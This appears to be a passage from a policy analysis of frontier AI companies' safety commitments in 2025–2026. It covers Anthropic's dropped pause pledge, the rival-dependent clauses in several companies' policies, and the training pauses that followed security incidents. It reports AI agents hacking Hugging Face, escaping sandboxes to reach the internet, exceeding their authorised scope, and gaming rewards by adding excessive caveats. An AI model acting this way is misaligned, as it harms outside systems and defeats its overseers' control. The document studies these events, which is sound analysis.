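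The new frameworks are weak evidence of sincerity because the companies had promised them at Seoul, and the British, South Korean and French governments still expected them. European regulators, Californian legislators and business customers also still cared about safety. So P, the value of other people's reactions, fell in January 2025 but not to zero.

Many of the promises were also easy to keep. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that they were broad and not "game-changing", and according to the article, companies would probably have worked on many of the same issues anyway. If C is close to zero, a company will keep the measure regardless of who is president.

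The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence of Anthropic's motives because they used extra computing power and blocked some legitimate customers. Anthropic introduced them four months after the US government had lost interest in safety commitments, which is evidence against the idea that it was acting for the White House. The timing is consistent with sincere adoption, though Anthropic may also have wanted to reassure its customers.

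The retreats are harder to interpret. In the month Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and competition intensified. Delays therefore put companies at a greater disadvantage just as the political benefit of delaying shrank, so the timing alone can't show which change mattered more.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

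Anthropic's policy change on 24 February 2026 is a more direct test, because the company cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason. Its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

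The pledge always had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

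Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, and it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The stricter standards, such as security that could withstand attackers backed by a powerful state, are now mostly recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

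Suppose a future model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon. Under its old pledge, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until adequate safeguards were in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model and to share policy recommendations with officials. It recommends stronger protection than that, but could release the model without it. Williams and Freund point out that the change left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and weakened only its promises about the future.

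### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the decision rule, this means R is smaller when a company pauses alone than when its rivals pause too, and pausing alone may even make R negative.

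This can't be the whole explanation, because the old escape clause already covered a reckless rival. Anthropic also acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, the biggest change was to Anthropic's obligation when it reaches a dangerous capability before anyone else. The old policy would have required it to wait, whereas the new one lets it go ahead in most cases because others might follow.

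Holden Karnofsky, the adviser who led the rewrite, gave a different main reason. Speaking for himself, he said he wanted to correct design flaws. The old policy's higher levels implied security against state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would damage the company and do little for the public.

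Karnofsky also admitted that the prospect of such a pause had put enormous pressure on Anthropic to judge that its models fell below the higher thresholds or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable judgements, but his admission is persuasive because it is awkward for Anthropic. It gives outsiders a reason to be more sceptical of the assessments Anthropic published under the old policy.

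Anthropic published one of those assessments on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite. It said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail, in writing, how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

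Williams and Freund explain that Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a single, much higher one, and that Anthropic no longer promises to write the case. A critic could reasonably conclude that the company raised the threshold just as its models were about to reach it. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic had already decided to do some of the work the old threshold would have required, by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models without waiting for them to cross it.

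February 2025 was also the month after Trump took office. Karnofsky acknowledged that sufficient regulation looked unlikely, but denied that recently realising this had prompted the change. The poor prospects for regulation may still have mattered, because the old escape clause relied on Anthropic persuading the US government to act, which would have been harder under a president who opposed new rules.

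### The critics' case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never had any faith in the policy and had been right to call it empty. Another commenter looked for a written prediction from before the change and found none, though an acquaintance remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024. "Empty" is too strong for a policy that led Anthropic to build its classifiers, but it may be fair for the promise to pause.

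Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted it wouldn't keep the pledge instead of quietly breaking it later. But he argued that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company, and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He expected the change to make other companies' promises less believable too. In his view, Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions and stop calling them commitments. He promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a serious cost to itself. (That November it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.)

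Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its example as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the goals on its Roadmap or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

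Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's decision after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the pledge and invoked the escape clause, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the pledge openly and publish more about the dangers, as it did. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the change gave up less than it seemed to.

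Anthropic could also have waited to drop the pledge until it constrained the company, in case the safeguards turned out to be achievable. Karnofsky answered that staff couldn't work towards two incompatible sets of goals, and that dropping the pledge at the last moment would show rivals that companies abandon such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. The second point is weaker than the first, because many people drew that conclusion anyway.

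Strategic signalling explains Anthropic's original pledge better than it explains the removal. A company that cared only about its image would probably have kept the pledge until it became a burden. Anthropic removed it early, which brought bad publicity and lost the trust of people who had taken its side. Sincere adoption can explain the removal, but only if Anthropic's leaders believed that pausing alone would do little good. That argument would also have been convenient for a company that just didn't want to lose money.

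Keeping partners engaged explains the change in one respect, since Anthropic stopped promising restraint that its rivals hadn't promised to match. But no rival had been pausing in return for Anthropic's pledge, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to losing a partner.

### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic did not abandon the idea of waiting altogether. An appendix to the new policy sets out three situations in which its obligations depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version of the text in less than five months, and it contains the following commitments:

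- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and release as needed until it has one. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.
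- **One competitor has found a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't necessarily have to delay anything.

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also happens if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if better methods and more hardware normally made training 9 times more powerful each year, the company would expect an 81-fold increase at the doubled pace.

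For a model at that level, the old and new policies compare as follows.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Wait for adequate safeguards | Wait for a strong safety argument or until the lead is gone |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Wait for adequate safeguards | Wait until protection matches theirs |
| A relevant rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to wait |
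| Evidence about rivals is unclear | Wait for adequate safeguards | Use best judgement |

The last row matters most in practice, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would wait by default unless it had a reason not to. The new policy requires it to wait only if it has clear evidence.

The second commitment is also fragile because it depends on every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive company could release Anthropic from its obligation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. All four would have them only 41% of the time. If Anthropic also had only a 50% chance of getting strong evidence of each company's safeguards, the condition would be met less than 3% of the time.

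The first commitment limits what Anthropic can lose. If it is six months ahead, it might have to wait up to six months, but it can resume once a rival catches up, however dangerous the models are by then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also waits for its rival, but both companies then slow down to match the progress of safety research. Appendix A includes such a step only if the rival also has strong safeguards.

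Karnofsky acknowledged these limits. He described this part of the policy as an attempt to signal intentions, not to solve a coordination problem, and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small. He was reluctant to promise more because Anthropic might then be bound to an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the appendix doesn't require it. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the Risk Report. It must also publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse in private, but they don't stop it from going ahead.

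### The threshold in November 2026

The new policy had its first serious test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

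This supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic struggled to rule out that a model had crossed a lower threshold, but never declared that one had. Once crossing a threshold no longer meant an automatic pause, it declared that a higher threshold had been met before it had a model that clearly met it. But a company has a legal duty to warn investors about important developments, which may have encouraged Anthropic to make the declaration early.

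The declaration that AI was dramatically accelerating its own development didn't necessarily require Anthropic to delay under Appendix A. Anthropic would also have needed either clear evidence that no competitor was close behind or strong evidence that all of its close rivals had good safeguards. On the first condition, Mathur reports that Dario Amodei said that same month that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

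Anthropic still had duties under the rest of the policy, including ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development. So far, its record on the promises that replaced the pledge looks fairly good. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects it had planned, and in August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), whose main section on misalignment runs to more than 60 pages. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. The company had aimed for the system to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme.

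This record shows that Anthropic is still investing in safety without the threat of a pause. But the new promises may be weaker than the old one, because the company chose goals it thought it could achieve and judges for itself whether it has met them.

### Rival-dependent clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their policies depend on competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 clause on marginal risk lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, as long as it stays more protective than that rival. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's because it concerns the industry's general behaviour rather than a particular release.

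OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default, as Anthropic did under its old policy. It may relax them if a rival is careless, but it doesn't have to. Under Appendix A, by contrast, Anthropic has to do more when its rivals behave well. The two approaches might lead to the same result if each company knew exactly what the others were doing, but OpenAI's is more cautious when evidence is scarce.

Together, the clauses could also let one careless company reduce the obligations of three others without any of them breaking a promise. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have safeguards rated 10, and a fourth company releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5 if it judged that this added little risk. Google DeepMind could then point to two companies with weaker safeguards instead of one, and Anthropic's duty to match strong competitors would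 no longer apply.

These clauses fit conditional cooperation well, but they also fit a sincere company that believes its safeguards achieve little once a rival has released the same capability without protection. They fit strategic signalling less well, because advertising an exception makes a promise less impressive. But publishing an exception also protects the company's reputation, because a company that later uses it can say it followed its own rules.

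The law may also encourage companies to promise less. California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, so an ambitious promise is riskier than it was in 2023. This probably doesn't explain much of Anthropic's rewrite, because the company had published a separate framework to meet its legal obligations. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised that document for being weaker than the main policy and having no binding rules on models used inside the company.

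### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

In early 2026, at about the time it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to give up limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in a conflict with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted fewer safeguards, so Anthropic risked losing it as a partner by keeping the limits.

Anthropic refused to give in, which suggests that keeping the government as a partner was not its main concern. It risked losing the department's business and being labelled a supply chain risk by the government, a possibility that the Council on Foreign Relations examined during the dispute. That label might have made other companies that work with the military wary of using its models.

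The decision rule still applies, but part of P is now negative. Suppose the only thing Anthropic loses by keeping the limits is a relationship worth 8. If staff, customers and foreign governments reward the refusal with goodwill worth 5, P is −3, so Anthropic will refuse only if it values the limits themselves at 3 or more. If it expects goodwill worth 9, it will refuse even if it doesn't care about surveillance or weapons. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence against partner retention as a motive, at least for this partner, but weaker evidence against signalling to other audiences.

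Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later gave the dispute as an example of a choice that had cost the company money. Amodei was replying to Calvin, who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's caution, including the dropped pledge and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei's other examples were strictly filtering biology questions, delaying Claude Mythos, supporting controls on chip exports, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been expensive and didn't consider any of them a scheme, but he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

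OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. This reduced Anthropic's bargaining power, since a customer with another supplier has less reason to accept restrictions it dislikes. OpenAI may have cared just as much about surveillance and weapons, but obtained protections in the contract or believed it could influence the department more as a supplier than as a critic. The important questions are which uses the contract rules out, who decides whether a use is allowed, and whether OpenAI can withdraw its model if it disagrees.

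Anthropic's two decisions also look inconsistent. It gave up the pause pledge partly because a pause would achieve little if other companies did not pause too. The same argument applied to its limits on military use, because the department could turn to a competitor, but Anthropic kept those limits.

The difference may arise because a company can survive the expense of refusing one customer's demands, whereas a pause of several years could end its position among the leading AI developers. Anthropic's leaders may also have objected to taking part in certain uses of AI, whether or not their refusal prevented those uses. The decision rule does not account for this motive separately, because R measures only how much a company values reducing risk. A company with such an objection would keep its restrictions even after a rival had made them largely ineffective.

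## Training pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model or stopped some training, and gave safety as a reason. The pauses and delays whose length is known lasted from 11 days to about four months. No company publicly made its decision conditional on a rival doing the same.

| Decision | Trigger | Duration | Known cost | First made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
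| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | The model's cyber capability | February to June, by Dario Amodei's count | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | April, before the summer's incidents |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | "Great cost", no figure | 18 August, after the incident |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | The same attack and the capability of its Astra model | Until 28 August, start undisclosed | No separate figure | 18 August, after the incident |
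| Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations and some training | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks for the training | No figure | 31 August, after the incidents |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mid-September, after rivals' incidents |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | A model's access to the internet | 11 days | Undisclosed | Late September, after the incident |
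| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open-ended | Undisclosed | 28 September, in the press |
| Anthropic postpones its next large training run | Security and alignment work, with no incident | At least six weeks | Undisclosed | 26 October, in its prospectus |

Customers could see that Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos Preview. But the training pauses happened inside the companies, so the public knew only what the companies chose to announce.

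### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic decided to release Mythos Preview only to selected partners, not to the public, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. In October, Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical technology blog Tech Trenches.

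If Amodei is right, this may have been the most expensive decision of the year. But ordinary testing would have taken some of those four months anyway, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

Even so, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic feared what customers might do with the model. It acted before the summer's incidents, so it wasn't repairing its reputation after them. It later compromised by giving the public access to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block hacking, and selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without them.

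### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this pause covered its latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks.

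OpenAI published that account on 18 August and described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had apparently ended before the public heard of it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause.

Astra had played no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the Critical level and promised to slow development. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview for that reason, but OpenAI was slowing development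 as well as release.

OpenAI did not impose the full halt that its framework requires for a Critical model. Work on Astra that met the company's new security standards continued, while many other workloads were delayed. On 1 September, OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It therefore never had to stop all work on a model it had formally classed as Critical. But it had accepted more than three weeks of delays on preliminary evidence, much as Anthropic had done when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

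OpenAI restarted its large RL run on 28 August. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold didn't necessarily delay the model it was about to sell.

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4–15 million, but this estimate excludes the cost of idle researchers and late products. The new monitoring may eventually cost more than the pause, because for as long as it continues it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. For every $100 million OpenAI spends on running those models, it would pay about another $20 million.

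### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August Anthropic maintained that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some training for several weeks. It did so because Claude had gained access to real systems or taken other unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, in incidents made public on 30 July and 4 August.

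Anthropic had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises. Most RL had restarted by 31 August, so the pause probably began before the company's mid-August statement. The statement doesn't strictly conflict with the account of the pause, because Anthropic had stopped particular environments, not all training. But a company that paused for publicity would probably have mentioned the pause at the time.

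A company's reasons for announcing a pause can differ from its reasons for pausing, and the eventual announcement is easier to explain as signalling, since it came 13 days after OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

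Anthropic also halted outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, which resumed by 31 August under stricter rules. Halting evaluations gives up less than halting training because the company can keep developing the model in the meantime, although missing tests may delay its release.

The same post describes earlier decisions that seem to have received little publicity at the time. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

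These decisions are better evidence that Anthropic valued the work itself than anything it announced at the time, because outsiders can't reward a measure they don't know about. They were also partly good business, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product and better security protects the company's most valuable files.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic had a further reason to slow down: it needed to repair its tests, whether or not outsiders were watching. It acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

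### OpenAI's second pause and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. In a statement included in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had escaped and reached the live internet during these exercises.

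OpenAI announced this pause within days but didn't announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. No rival had agreed to wait for as long as OpenAI did, but one that had would have stayed idle for three weeks too long. A delay like this could break a joint slowdown of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh modelled.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A month earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope. Giving up the release probably cost OpenAI more than pausing training for 11 days did, though it could still sell the original Astra, and business customers might not have wanted an agent that exceeded its limits.

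### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The think tank IFP identifies three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

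akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, according to IFP. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

The request was for the ability to slow down later, and it committed neither the employees nor their employers to do anything. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several criticisms, including that the industry wanted the US government to stop work it could stop itself. Signatories could reply that a company that stops alone may achieve little, which would justify asking for a joint slowdown but not doing nothing in the meantime.

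The letter probably didn't start that summer's pauses, although Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it with doing so. Both companies attribute the pauses to security incidents, and OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. The letter may still have made the pauses easier to defend inside the companies.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

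In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones might behave. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, which would make the company easier to check but wouldn't slow it down. Limits on speed would require agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Since laws take time, Anthropic's co-founder also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

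Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A conditional cooperator would want such an arrangement, but so would a company trying to protect its lead. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed this, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has his own reasons to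 fear such a group.

### The replies from rivals and governments

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. He also wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting, and that slower progress would be "well worth this cost". He had likewise written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

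Other leaders promised less. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's direction correct but thought the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* distinguished this reply from an endorsement of the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent customers from misusing it, but a company that continued its research in private could still build a hidden lead of the sort that makes rivals afraid to slow down.

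Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He was using the delay as evidence that a company could manage its own risks, an argument a company might also make against regulation. Outsiders can't tell how much Meta gave up without knowing how long it waited or what it found.

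President Trump accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that wouldn't materialise and said "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. His rejection removed the government support that Amodei's plan needed, and the Joint Commitment he signed later that month set no limit on speed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

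With both governments opposed, what Anthropic would do without their help was more informative than its call for coordination.

### What Anthropic did without an agreement

By late October Anthropic had decided to postpone pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside proposals for a federal law. Pretraining would start in January instead of November. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety research immediately.

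Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the extra time had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own waiting period is two weeks. If the company is sincere, the difference shows roughly how much of its restraint depends on its rivals, since it would accept the longer wait if everyone had to. But a company that expected no such law could also ask for a long wait, knowing it would probably never have to observe one.

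Six weeks is also much less than a year, the shorter of the delays that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, and one company's postponement doesn't slow the others. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the plan a step in the right direction but argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and an international agreement. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

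### Why the companies held back

Security failures best explain the timing of the summer and September pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic had learned that their test environments leaked, and a company can't safely run powerful agents in a faulty environment until it is repaired. A company could pause for this reason without much concern for the public, because escaped agents could also damage its own systems. Security failures don't explain the restriction on Mythos Preview or the November postponement.

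Legal risk probably mattered too, although neither company gave it as a reason. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Continuing the same tests after learning that they could harm other people would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. Avoiding that legal risk counts towards R in the decision rule.

The companies also needed to keep their staff. Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. He also thought the effort to avoid releasing misaligned models was legitimate. Researchers can therefore be partners too, and they are better placed than most outsiders to know whether a pause is real.

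The planned share sales are a weaker explanation. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that investors were paying for Anthropic's "safety credibility" and that Amodei's September essay reinforced it. TheWrap added that the call for a slowdown could lower expectations of how fast the company should move. But investors also want growth. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's prospectus listed the delay to its next model among the risks and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue.

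Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, less than two weeks after they were listed. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Amodei describes influencing competitors as a central part of Anthropic's strategy. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says this has almost always made those companies more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits his account. The pauses fit it less well, because Anthropic announced its summer pause only after most of it was over, and OpenAI's pauses followed problems of its own.

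Concern about the danger is therefore a credible part of the explanation, but the pauses are weak evidence of how much the companies would give up because of it. They were mostly short, and most came when the companies had other strong reasons to stop. The Mythos restriction and the November postponement are better evidence of sincerity because no known security failure forced either decision, though Anthropic was also preparing to present itself to investors as the careful company.

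### The position in December 2026

The pauses that followed the security incidents had mostly ended by December. OpenAI had restarted its largest run and its frontier training, though in September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the patches.

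Anthropic had resumed its evaluations and most reinforcement learning by the end of August. It kept releasing products while it campaigned for a slower pace, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It had since paused general release of some newer models until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse, and delayed full internal use of another.

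Pretraining also remained postponed. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work in January, but it alone will decide whether that work is good enough.

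## What outsiders can verify about a company's motives

A company may delay a model because it fears an attack or because it wants to impress investors, and in either case it may wait the same number of weeks and publish the same explanation. To tell these motives apart, outsiders have to judge how much more likely the delay was under one than under the other. If a company with either motive would probably have waited, the delay is weak evidence of which one it had.

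### How much an act reveals

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of the change in belief:

odds after the act = odds before × (probability of the act if sincere ÷ probability of the act if strategic).

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, where a strategic company acts only to influence an audience. Suppose also that sincere companies sign a pledge with probability 0.9 and strategic ones with probability 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so a signature raises the observer's belief that the company is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. If sincere companies take a more demanding act with probability 0.6 and strategic ones with probability 0.1, the ratio is 6, and seeing a company take that act raises the belief from 50% to about 86%.

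| What the observer sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company signs the pledge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Company refuses to sign | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Company takes the demanding act | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Company doesn't take it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

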